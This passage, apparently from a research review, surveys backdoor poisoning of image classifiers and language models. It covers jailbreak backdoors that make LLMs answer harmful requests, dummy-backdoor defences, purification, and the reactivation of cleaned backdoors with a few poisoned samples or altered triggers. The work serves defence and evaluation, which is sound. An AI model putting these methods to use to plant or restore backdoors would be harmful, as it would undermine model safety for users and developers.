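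Forgetting is a more likely cause of this than limited capacity, because the network easily held all ten triggers when it learned them together. A network tends to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on new data that doesn't include it. Further training on clean images might therefore have weakened the single-pixel backdoor too, but the experiment did not include that control.

The paper also describes its design inconsistently. In one place, successive attackers stamp their triggers on the same images, and in another they use separate images and the earlier poison stays in the dataset. If they share images, each new attacker spoils the previous attacker's training examples, which would explain the losses without any competition inside the model.

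Some weakened backdoors recovered after a later attack. BadNets had dropped to 45% and returned to 100% after the network learned the input-aware trigger. The Trojan pattern activated the input-aware backdoor on 93.66% of images, and the input-aware pattern activated the Trojan backdoor on 79.18%. Li and colleagues suggest that these triggers have similar pixel patterns. An attacker whose backdoor has faded could therefore benefit from someone else's later attack, though this isn't compounding in the usual sense because the later poisoning helps the earlier one.

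In the hybrid version, a single attacker blends four triggers into each poisoned image. The blend worked at least 90% of the time, but its parts were less reliable alone. One of them, a colour filter called Nash, worked 96.70% of the time early in training but only 52.86% by the end. Another, WaNet, fell from 45.81% to 21.37%. The network also responded for a while to two triggers that weren't in the blend, but it had stopped by the end of training. Counting the triggers that worked midway through training would have exaggerated the finished model's weakness.

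### Planting a backdoor to get rid of one

If a new backdoor can displace an old one, a defender could plant one deliberately. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a defence called PDB, in which the developer plants a defensive backdoor during training to override any that poisoned data might install. This requires control over training, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

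*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works on finished models. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to comply with harmful requests when they contain the word "BadMagic", then fine-tunes it again to refuse those same requests. Removing this known backdoor is meant to disable the unknown one as well.

The first half of this procedure poisons an already poisoned model, so the results are useful beyond the defence. The unknown backdoors also made the model give harmful answers. Their triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests that the model didn't refuse.

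| Model and first trigger | First trigger, original model | After planting the second backdoor | After removing the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, string | 83.84% | 80.81% | 1.01% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, style | 92.93% | 91.92% | 7.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, structure | 77.78% | 79.80% | 2.02% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, string | 84.85% | 87.88% | 1.01% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, style | 87.88% | 93.94% | 3.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, structure | 74.75% | 79.80% | 1.01% |
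| Mistral-7B, string | 77.78% | 88.89% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B, style | 86.87% | 91.92% | 1.01% |
| Mistral-7B, structure | 54.55% | 61.62% | 0.00% |

Planting the second backdoor didn't displace the first. The first trigger became slightly more effective in seven of the nine cases, and the average rise was about 4 points. Each request counts for one point, so the individual changes are small, but they don't support the idea that a new backdoor displaces an existing one with the same purpose.

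The first backdoor sometimes made a model respond to the second trigger before that trigger had been planted. In the Llama model with the random-string backdoor, the defender's trigger, "BadMagic", already got past refusals on 33.33% of requests, compared with 5.05% for requests with no trigger. For Qwen the figures were 34.34% and 14.14%. These models had apparently learned to respond to odd strings in general. In models with the style and structure backdoors, "BadMagic" had little or no effect before it was planted. Once planted, it worked on 73% to 84% of requests across all nine models. Iwahana and colleagues didn't plant it in clean models for comparison, so it's unknown whether the early response made the second backdoor stronger or reduced the amount of poison it needed.

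The paper doesn't discuss a more worrying result from a further test. The team trained models with all three unknown backdoors plus the dummy, and measured how often they failed to refuse harmful requests without an added trigger. Qwen failed to refuse 42% of them, compared with an average of 8% for its versions with one unknown backdoor and the dummy. The rate rose from 5% to 14% for Llama and from 10% to 23% for Mistral. Several jailbreak backdoors together may therefore weaken refusals even for users who don't use a trigger. But these models probably saw more harmful examples in total, and a trigger as broad as a sentence structure may match some ordinary requests by accident. Each figure also comes from only 99 requests.

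The defensive benefit came from removing the dummy backdoor, which cut the first trigger's success rate to between 0% and 7%. Extra training on refusals alone was much less effective on Llama, where the random-string trigger still succeeded 57.58% of the time and the style trigger 87.88%. A defender therefore has to plant a known backdoor and then remove it.

To find out why this works, the team measured the average change that each trigger causes in the model's internal activity, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers, and compared these changes for pairs of backdoors. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, backdoors of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers, and those of different types scored 0.6 to 0.8. The triggers enter the model in different ways but seem to take much the same route from refusal to compliance, so blocking that route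 for one trigger blocks it for others. As the team acknowledges, similar answers could also produce similar activity, so the scores alone don't prove that the backdoors share a mechanism.

Planting the dummy did weaken some backdoors in a different task, where they made Mistral begin its answers with an insult. The sentence-structure trigger's success rate fell from 96% to 32%, but the style trigger's fell only from 98.5% to 87.5%, and the random string's stayed at 100%. Overwriting was therefore unreliable, and it also lowered the model's general helpfulness score by about a fifth or more in all three cases.

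The defender also has to guess what the unknown backdoor does. A dummy built for the insult task didn't reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor, presumably because the two behaviours use different routes. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different goals and removing them together, though this takes more computation and might make the model less useful. They haven't tested the method against a poisoner who expects it and builds a backdoor that changes the model's activity in some other direction.

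## Does cleaning a poisoned model remove the added risk?

Purification is meant to remove a backdoor from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually judge it by the attack success rate afterwards, and current methods often bring that close to zero. In image classifiers, however, a backdoor that no longer works may still be partly present. Several purified models relearned their backdoor from one to ten poisoned images, while a clean model given the same images hardly learned it.

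### How purification works

The defender normally has the suspect model and a small set of clean examples, but doesn't know the trigger. The simplest treatment is to fine-tune the model on the clean examples, but this often fails to remove the backdoor. A backdoored model already makes few errors on clean examples, so fine-tuning does little to change the weights that respond to the trigger.

In pruning, the defender removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and usually fine-tunes the rest of the network. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lethe* that this relies on backdoor neurons staying inactive on those inputs. Pruning can reduce accuracy, and it works badly when the same neurons serve both the backdoor and the model's real task.

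In unlearning, the defender trains the model to give the right answer even when the trigger is present. A defender who doesn't have the real trigger needs a substitute, which can be either a trigger reconstructed from the model or a set of adversarial examples. The result then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real trigger.

A success rate near zero shows only that the original trigger no longer changes the answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier typically scores the correct label 4 points above the poisoner's label, and that the trigger adds 10 points to the poisoner's label. If purification cuts those 10 points to 3, the attack fails on a typical image. But a later attacker who uses the trigger needs to add only a little over 1 more point, compared with more than 4 on a clean model.

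### Bringing the backdoor back with a few images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured "post-purification robustness", or how well a cleaned model resists the return of its backdoor. They purified backdoored classifiers, then trained each one for five passes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 1 to 10 carried the original trigger and the poisoner's label. They did the same to a classifier that had never been poisoned. This is close to the experiment that most work on repeated poisoning lacks, but here the model was cleaned between the two attacks, and both attacks used the same trigger.

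They tested five purification methods. ANP prunes neurons, FT-SAM and FST are modified forms of fine-tuning on clean data, I-BAU unlearns adversarial examples, and BTI-DBF unlearns a reconstructed trigger. For comparison, they also tried "exact purification", in which a defender who knows the real trigger trains the model on correctly labelled images containing it. The table gives the attack success rate before and after retraining on the poisoned images, for an 18-layer network originally trained on data that was 5% poison. The Blended attack mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, and the SSBA attack uses a different hidden trigger for each image. The last row is the team's own remedy.

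| Model | BadNet (5 images) | Blended (1 image) | SSBA (10 images) | Label-consistent (2 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.57% → 0.20% | 0.90% → 8.12% | 0.61% → 1.26% | 0.81% → 1.33% |
| ANP | 4.24% → 100% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 0.92% → 97.92% |
| I-BAU | 1.61% → 100% | 5.77% → 100% | 1.63% → 93.99% | 2.49% → 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 2.14% → 100% | 2.01% → 78.93% | 4.80% → 72.20% | 3.14% → 97.91% |
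| FST | 0.78% → 100% | 0.81% → 99.87% | 0.63% → 85.53% | 0.41% → 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08% → 100% | 0.00% → 99.8% | 2.46% → 68.57% | 2.64% → 99.97% |
| Exact purification | 0.94% → 1.08% | 3.37% → 4.93% | 0.53% → 2.47% | 0.52% → 0.41% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.14% → 3.90% | 1.67% → 2.69% | 1.24% → 3.31% | 4.92% → 8.31% |

After the second poisoning, the attack worked 91% of the time on average on models purified with the five standard methods and 2.7% of the time on the clean model. The difference is about 88 percentage points on the measure used for compounding. One poisoned image among 1,000 fully restored the Blended backdoor in the model purified with I-BAU.

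The clean model's resistance suggests that the weakness is left over from the first poisoning. Results from models that underwent exact purification rule out purification itself as the cause. These models were also poisoned and fine-tuned, but they resisted the second attack about as well as the clean model did.

However, the gap depends on how many poisoned images are used. Min and colleagues chose small numbers partly because using 10 BadNet images instead of 5 would have significantly raised the attack's success on the clean model too. For that backdoor, the poisoner needs only a handful fewer images, which matters if they can place only a few but makes little difference if they can place a hundred.

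The backdoor also didn't return in every case. On a 50-layer network cleaned with I-BAU, the BadNet attack's success rate reached only 17.94%, against 4.10% on the clean model. When only 1% of the original data was poisoned, a Blended backdoor pruned with ANP stayed at 0.82%, below the clean model's 2.77%. But on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes, 10 to 35 poisoned images raised the success rate on purified models to between 38% and 100%, while clean models stayed below 3%.

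All these tests reused the old trigger. They show that the original poisoner, or someone else who has learned the trigger, can restore the backdoor with little effort, but not that a new attacker with a different trigger could poison a purified model more easily than a clean one.

### Why the backdoor returns so quickly

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the purified one, W₁:

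W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁.

The mixture is the purified model at t = 1 and becomes the backdoored one as t falls to 0. For the standard methods, attack success tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For exact purification, attack success was still at or below 2% at that point and rose only when the backdoored model made up more than 80%. The standard methods had apparently ended soon after the backdoor stopped working, so a little training in the wrong direction was enough to bring it back.

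The team's remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the weights further away. At each step, it calculates how the weights should change at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model than the current weights W:

W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.

It then applies that change to W itself. The backdoor is more active at this nearby point than at W, so training continues to correct it after the success rate at W has reached zero. The parameter ρ sets how far back from W this point is. After retraining, the Blended backdoor's success rate returned to 33.29% when ρ was 0.1, but only to 2.69% when ρ was 0.5. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.03% to 93.34%.

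The remedy uses the same reconstructed triggers as BTI-DBF, so better triggers can't explain its success. Combining those triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation also failed, with all four backdoors returning to at least 92%. The direction the weights move in therefore seems to matter, as the team's explanation predicts.

Path-Aware Minimization was somewhat less reliable than the paper's summary of its results suggests. The summary gives an average attack success rate after retraining of below 4.5% on all three datasets, but the table for Tiny ImageNet shows an average of 7.48%, with 14.26% for SSBA. The team also used different values of ρ for different backdoors on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the type of backdoor can't choose ρ that way, though the team suggests raising it until accuracy falls to a set minimum.

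In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retraining test with three purification methods, including the newer SAU. The attack success rate again rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models resisted the attack. They point out that Path-Aware Minimization is limited by the quality of its reconstructed triggers, which is poor for backdoors entangled with ordinary image features.

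The team bases its explanation on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to forget earlier training. A network forgets most when the new task changes it in the same ways as the old task did. The team argues that to remove a backdoor completely, the unlearning task must resemble the backdoor task and not interfere with the clean task. This would explain why exact purification works and why clean examples, which hardly involve the backdoor, often don't remove it. The team built a purification method on this principle and reports that the attack success rate stayed low when the purified models were attacked again.

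### Reactivating a backdoor without retraining

An attacker often can't add to a purified model's training data. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) examines whether a slightly altered version of the original trigger can still work on a purified model whose weights stay fixed.

They first measured how much of the backdoor remained. They identified the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model, then compared those neurons' activity on triggered images across models. If S is the similarity to the backdoored model in one layer, the layer's score is

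(S_purified − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean).

For example, if a layer's similarity is 0.8 for the purified model, 0.3 for the clean one and 1 for the backdoored one, its score is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average of these scores over all layers, and it is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. The coefficient often stayed high after purification had reduced the attack success rate to almost zero. It was especially high for FST, which resets the network's last layer and so may disconnect the backdoor without removing it.

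The team then tried to reactivate seven kinds of backdoor after six purification methods on CIFAR-10. After purification, the original triggers worked 17% of the time on average. Altered versions of the triggers worked 94% of the time when the attacker could read the model's weights, and 60% when the attacker could only send it images and see its scores. Both attacks required the original trigger and 1,000 poisoned images, and the attack without access to the weights also required up to 10,000 queries per image.

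Those headline increases of 77 and 43 percentage points come from comparing two triggers on the same purified models. But the differences between purified and clean models are much smaller. Each cell in the table gives the success rate on the clean model, then on purified ones.

| Network and images | Attacker reads the weights | Attacker only sends queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% → 93.92% | 56.98% → 59.93% |
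| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% → 71.04% | 14.02% → 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.33% → 67.14% | 50.87% → 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% → 85.15% | 43.60% → 51.04% |
| Average | 61.72% → 79.31% | 41.37% → 53.40% |

The altered triggers fooled clean models 41% to 62% of the time on average, much as other adversarial examples do. The leftover backdoor raised the attack's success rate by only about 18 percentage points for an attacker who had the model's weights and 12 for one who didn't. On Tiny ImageNet, the increases were 31 and 27 points, respectively.

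Even these differences include results from models where purification failed. One of the six methods, Neural Cleanse, left four of the seven CIFAR-10 backdoors working at least 97% of the time. Excluding it lowers the query-only success rate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 57.6%, almost the same as on the clean model. In that setting, the other five methods removed nearly all of the extra vulnerability to this attack.

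In a third version, the attacker has no access to the target model, so they purify models of their own, prepare the trigger on those, and use it on the target. The reported average success rates range from 70% to 99.5%, depending on the purification method. These figures may contain an error, because the FT-SAM results are identical for every backdoor to the I-BAU results in the full-access test. The team's clean-model comparison doesn't cover this version, so it's unclear how much of its success depends on the old backdoor.

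Min and colleagues also developed an attack that reactivates backdoors through a model's inputs. It raised the success rate on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points and hardly worked on clean ones. But an earlier version had fooled clean models too, and they had adjusted the attack to avoid this. The low success rate on clean models shows that the attack uses what remains of the backdoor, but not that a clean model would resist an attacker free to make any small change to the input. The experiments also relied on a retrained copy of the purified model, so preparing the attack takes more than sending queries. When the target had undergone a different kind of purification, the success rate averaged 32.1%.

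### Removing the backdoor's directions from the weights

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the backdoor directly from the weights of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, models that answer questions about images or caption them. In the main experiments, the poisoner used 3,000 examples to fine-tune only the adapter, which passes image information to the language model. The backdoor made the model add "you have been hacked lol" to its answers or give that phrase as the whole answer.

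The method, OrthoPurify, needs the original weights from before fine-tuning, which are public for these models. Subtracting them from the suspect weights W gives the update ΔW, everything that fine-tuning changed. The defender also fine-tunes the original weights very briefly on 64 clean examples, to see what an honest update looks like, and compares the main directions of the two updates. For all six backdoors tested on LLaVA, most directions differed by less than 30°, but at least one differed by more than 70°. OrthoPurify removes every main direction that differs by more than 50°. If the columns of a matrix D are these directions, the purified weights are

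W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

The product ΔW·D·Dᵀ is the part of the update that lies in the removed directions, so removing it leaves the rest of the fine-tuning unchanged.

OrthoPurify, which removes chosen directions from a poisoned model's update, reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main combinations of model, task and backdoor. Removing the same number of random directions from LLaVA left average success rates between 37% and 71%, so the choice of directions matters. Four earlier defences, including clean fine-tuning and pruning, left at least 93% of the update's strength in the backdoor's directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%.

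The team then poisoned purified LLaVA models again with 10 to 500 samples, using the BadNet and TrojVLM backdoors. For two pruning methods, attack success rates became high again with as few as 50 samples. They rose substantially more slowly after OrthoPurify.

This agrees with the results for image classifiers, but it is weaker evidence of leftover vulnerability because one of the two pruning methods, CLP, had not properly removed the backdoors. After CLP, BadNet still worked 59.77% of the time and TrojVLM 50.59%, so those models had little to relearn. Fine-Pruning is the better test because it had reduced those rates to 0.59% and 3.71%.

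The published comparison also lacks a model that was never poisoned. Yang and colleagues say that OrthoPurify forces the attacker to rebuild the backdoor "from scratch", but checking this requires knowing how many samples it takes to backdoor a never-poisoned model. At the usual poison rate of 10%, about 300 samples installed the original backdoor, so a model that relearns it from 500 may be no weaker than one that was never poisoned. The speed of the backdoor's return at 50 samples more strongly suggests a remaining weakness.

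A poisoner who knows about OrthoPurify can try to keep the backdoor's directions close to benign ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with BadNet on LLaVA, and OrthoPurify still removed the backdoor when they lowered its threshold from 50° to 20°. Forcing the directions even closer to benign ones made the backdoor stop working.

### Purified language models

No published study appears to have run the full retraining test on a text-only language model, giving purified and never-poisoned copies the same few poisoned samples. Min and colleagues listed generative models as future work. Existing studies of language models mostly test whether purification stops the backdoor, not whether a purified model remains more vulnerable to further attacks than one that was never poisoned.

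Training a poisoned model on clean text alone can leave a backdoor intact. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put eight backdoors into models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Three unusual words triggered each backdoor, making the model switch language, for example, or write in capitals. As a control, the team trained the models on roughly 84 million tokens of clean text, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

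Unlearning one backdoor, by contrast, could suppress others. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German, the trigger for French also stopped working. Backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived the removal of other kinds. Removing one backdoor suppressed another more strongly when removing each of them changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. This is consistent with the idea that unlearning has to affect the same parts of the network as the backdoor.

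Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor relies on the same kind of transfer. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with that approach. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. It also concludes that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. If so, a purified agent may still recognise the trigger without acting on it, and an attacker would only need to restore the action, though this remains to be tested.

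The same approach failed for a text retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the backdoor planted by the defender worked 100% of the time after training and 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor remained. A defender who tested only the planted backdoor would have thought the purification had succeeded.

*Lethe* instead dilutes the backdoor. The defender trains a clean model on less than 10% of the original data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The defender also adds harmless background information to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. Across five language models, this reduced attack success by up to 98%. But the merged weights still come partly from the backdoored model, so a test with a few new poisoned samples would be especially useful.

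### Cleaning or retraining

Retraining from scratch on clean data produces a comparable model with no backdoor to reactivate. It should also remove any side effects of the poison, such as extra sensitivity to adversarial examples. The purification tests above mostly measured whether the old backdoor still worked or could return, so they provide little evidence about these side effects.

To retrain, however, the developer has to know which data to leave out, because training on the same data would install the backdoor again. A few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find in a language model's pretraining text, but a filter may not have to find them all. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents were too few to install the backdoor, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough to prevent it, though a poisoner who expects filtering can add more documents.

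Someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither the training data nor the means to repeat the training. Zhu, Wei and colleagues assume this kind of defender, who has too few clean examples to train a new model. Purification is then the practical option, but *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) points out that most leading methods assume access to an additional dataset, which can be a serious limitation in practice. OrthoPurify needs few clean examples but also requires the original weights.

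The choice is easier when the poison entered during fine-tuning and the developer trusts the model they started from. They can discard the fine-tuned weights and fine-tune the starting model again on clean data, which takes far less computation than pretraining. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, two passes through 1,000 clean examples took about 25 minutes on two graphics cards. At that speed, two passes through 3,000 examples, the size of the original fine-tuning set, would take about 75 minutes.

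The starting weights matter more here than the amount of training. After those 25 minutes of clean training on the backdoored weights, BadNet still worked 98.44% of the time. The same training on the original weights would have produced a model never trained on the poison, though perhaps a less capable one if 1,000 examples were too few. OrthoPurify took 46 seconds and kept most of what the model had learned from the full 3,000 examples, which makes it attractive when the developer doesn't have enough clean data to repeat the fine-tuning.

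A developer who knows the trigger can use exact purification, a less demanding alternative to retraining. It needed only a small set of correctly labelled images, some with the trigger added, and left Min and colleagues' classifiers about as hard to poison again as the clean one. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But it deals only with the trigger the developer has found, so a second, unknown backdoor could survive. With BTI-DBF, where the trigger was only approximately right, the backdoors returned to between 69% and 100%.

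Neither retraining nor exact purification prevents a model from being poisoned again. Min and colleagues' clean classifier did not learn the backdoor from five BadNet images but would have begun to learn it from ten. A developer who retrains and then keeps collecting data from the same source may therefore soon have a poisoned model again.

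## How should a developer test for added risk and respond to a poisoning?

Many of the experiments on compounding had no matched clean model, or only one. A developer who controls the training process can train several, at least if the model is small enough to train repeatedly.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer first trains several clean models and several poisoned ones, keeping everything but the poison the same between the two groups. Within each group, the models differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer then checks that the poison worked, because a model that never learned its backdoor can't be used to test how a backdoor affects other attacks.

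Next, the developer decides whether the second attacker can read the weights or only send queries, how many queries and how much computing time they get, and whether they know the trigger. These limits have to be the same for the poisoned and clean models. If an attacker spends an hour searching for a jailbreak string on each poisoned model, they should also spend an hour on each clean one. Testing the clean models only with strings found on the poisoned ones would make the clean models look safer than they are.

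The developer then runs the attack on every model and compares the average success rates of the two groups.

Software for much of this already exists. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a library of attacks and defences that work on any model in a common format. The library was built to study the side effects of defences, but a developer could use it to run the same attacks on clean and poisoned models.

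One of their experiments shows why a single training run isn't enough. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to classify film reviews and repeated each training run five times. With 67 poisoned reviews out of 67,349, the backdoor worked 98.3% of the time on average. With six poisoned reviews, the average was 19.2%, but individual runs ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%. A developer who trained only one of those models might have concluded that the backdoor had failed, or that it worked a third of the time.

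### How many attempts and how many models

Suppose a jailbreak works 20% of the time on clean models and 25% on poisoned ones. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the 5% level). The number of attempts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 attempts per group. Telling 20% from 22.5% would take about 4,200.

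The attempts also have to be independent. A thousand rewordings of ten prompts contain much less information than a thousand different prompts. Repeated attempts on one model have a similar problem, because they measure that model very precisely but don't show how much another training run would differ from it. With m models in each group and k attempts on each, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

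2σ²/m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (m × k),

where σ is the spread of the true success rate between training runs. More attempts reduce only the second term.

If σ is 5 percentage points, two models trained in the same way will typically differ by about 7 points. With one model per group, the developer couldn't tell whether a 5-point difference came from the poison, even after a million attempts. The developer would need about 27 models per group with 100 attempts on each model, or about 16 with unlimited attempts. These figures are slightly too low because the developer has to estimate σ from the same models.

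The value of σ can vary widely. Waheed and colleagues' standard errors imply that σ for the backdoor's own success rate was about 13 points between runs with six poisoned reviews and under 3 points with 67. It may be different for a later attack, so a small pilot study is worth running first.

The final report should treat each model as one observation. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on five clean models 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% of the time, and on five poisoned models 21%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 29% of the time. The average success rate is 5 percentage points higher on the poisoned models, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 9.3. The poison probably does make the attack easier, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large.

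A developer who tests many attacks is also more likely to get a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% even if the poison has no effect. Using a 0.5% level for each test lowers this to about 5%, but requires more attempts and more models to detect the same effect.

Most developers cannot pretrain a large language model twice, but they can still run the test on smaller models or on the fine-tuning stage, where the runs share most of their training and each takes fairly little compute. A result from a small model may not hold for a large one, so it is better evidence that an effect can occur than of how large it will be.

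### When a defence makes another attack easier

Testing a defence only against the attack it targets can also be misleading. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed published research on how defences affect other attacks. Adversarial training, for example, makes a model harder to fool with small input changes but easier to attack with membership inference. The model must also fit altered copies of its training images, which widens the difference between how it behaves on training images and on new ones.

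Duddu and colleagues think most such effects come from overfitting and memorisation. They list related properties of a model, such as how far its training examples lie from the decision boundary, and record how each defence changes each property and how each property affects each attack. These records allow rough predictions. For example, differentially private training tends to leave examples closer to the boundary, so it should make adversarial examples easier to find. Some studies report this, but another found that private training could make a model more robust, depending on its settings. Duddu and colleagues treat such predictions as conjectures that still need to be tested by experiment.

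Removing poison from a dataset can reduce the privacy of people whose records were relatively safe before. Filters often remove examples that look unusual, on the assumption that poison is unusual too, but they also remove genuine rare records. When the developer retrains without these, the model memorises other records instead, which makes those records easier to identify through membership inference.

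A defence's side effect may also depend on the amount of poison. Waheed and colleagues tested whether differentially private training, which is meant to protect records, also weakens backdoors. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in their film-review model.

| Poisoned reviews | Ordinary training | Private, ε = 8 | Private, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
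| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records that push the weights in the same direction still have a large combined influence. Depending on the dose chosen, the defence would have appeared in a test at a single dose to stop the backdoor almost completely, about half the time or hardly ever. Private training lowered accuracy by up to 2 points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

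By contrast, a filter called ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as out of place, kept the backdoor's success rate near 8% at every dose. It removed the trigger, the odd string "cf", from every test input. A trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to detect.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

Adversarial training may also make a model easier to poison, as Weng, Lee and Wu reported at NeurIPS 2020 in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images and left the labels correct, which makes a fairly weak backdoor. They then trained two networks of the same design, one normally and one with adversarial training. Each cell in the table gives the result for normal training, then for adversarial training.

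| Images | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

The backdoor became much more effective on all three datasets. The pattern was the same when a smaller share of the images was poisoned. With 1% poisoned, the backdoor's success rate rose from 15.2% to 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 20.8% on ImageNet. A different defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee against small input changes, also raised the success rate, from 36.3% to 92.4% on MNIST.

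Weng and colleagues looked for the cause in maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answers. The adversarially trained network relied more on large, visible features, because adversarial training penalises reliance on faint patterns that a small change can erase. A sticker is visible and always appears with the same label, so the network learns it readily. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Removing the blue from a small region also worked better as a trigger after adversarial training. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%, although the team considers it a faint feature, which such training should discourage.

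They also tested how adversarial training affects defences against backdoors. Two methods look for poisoned examples by their unusual activity inside a network. With normal training and a 5% dose of wrongly labelled poison, 81.6% to 100% of the examples these methods removed were really poisoned. With adversarial training and correctly labelled poison, only about 50% were. A third method, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. It did better with adversarial training and correctly labelled poison, where a complicated trigger on ImageNet still worked 4.0% of the time afterwards, compared with 39.8% in the other case. But the two cases differ in both training method and labels, so adversarial training may not be responsible for either change.

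Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the trade-off depends on how adversarial training is done. On CIFAR-10, a patch backdoor became more effective as they increased the allowed change to each pixel during training up to 12 levels out of 255, a range that includes the 8 levels Weng and colleagues had used. At 16 levels the backdoor almost stopped working, but the model's accuracy was only about 70%.

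The kind of change made to the training images mattered more. When Gao and colleagues trained on images whose pixels they had moved rather than recoloured, the patch backdoor's success fell from 100% to 3.03%, and accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Moving pixels distorts the patch, so the network can't rely on its exact shape. This method worked poorly against a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training, with colour changes limited to only 4 levels, reduced that trigger's success from 98.47% to 4.56%.

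A developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, so the team combined both kinds of training. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.24% to 2.44%. Accuracy fell by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 20 on CIFAR-100, a large loss for a model that may not be poisoned.

Other tests of adversarial training also gave mixed results. In Manoj and Blum's experiments, a backdoor that always worked after normal training worked at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduced Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is itself a kind of adversarial change. Grond survived adversarial training in all three network designs tested. Manoj and Blum also found that a model's loss on altered training images rose with the amount of poison, and they suggest using this loss as a warning sign.

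Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove natural backdoors either. Tao and colleagues searched adversarially trained ImageNet models for one type of natural backdoor. They found a trigger that worked 20% of the time on one model, and another that worked 60% of the time on a model trained to withstand larger changes.

Some researchers try to defend against backdoor and adversarial attacks together. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that a backdoored model represents adversarial examples and triggered images similarly, and uses this in a joint defence. On a subset of ImageNet, the defended model's accuracy under adversarial attack was 79.89%, about the same as with adversarial training alone, and the paper reports that the defence also stops current backdoors. The trade-off that Weng and colleagues found is therefore not universal,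 but it is a good reason to retest a model for backdoors after making it more robust to adversarial attacks.

### Tracing the poison and rolling back

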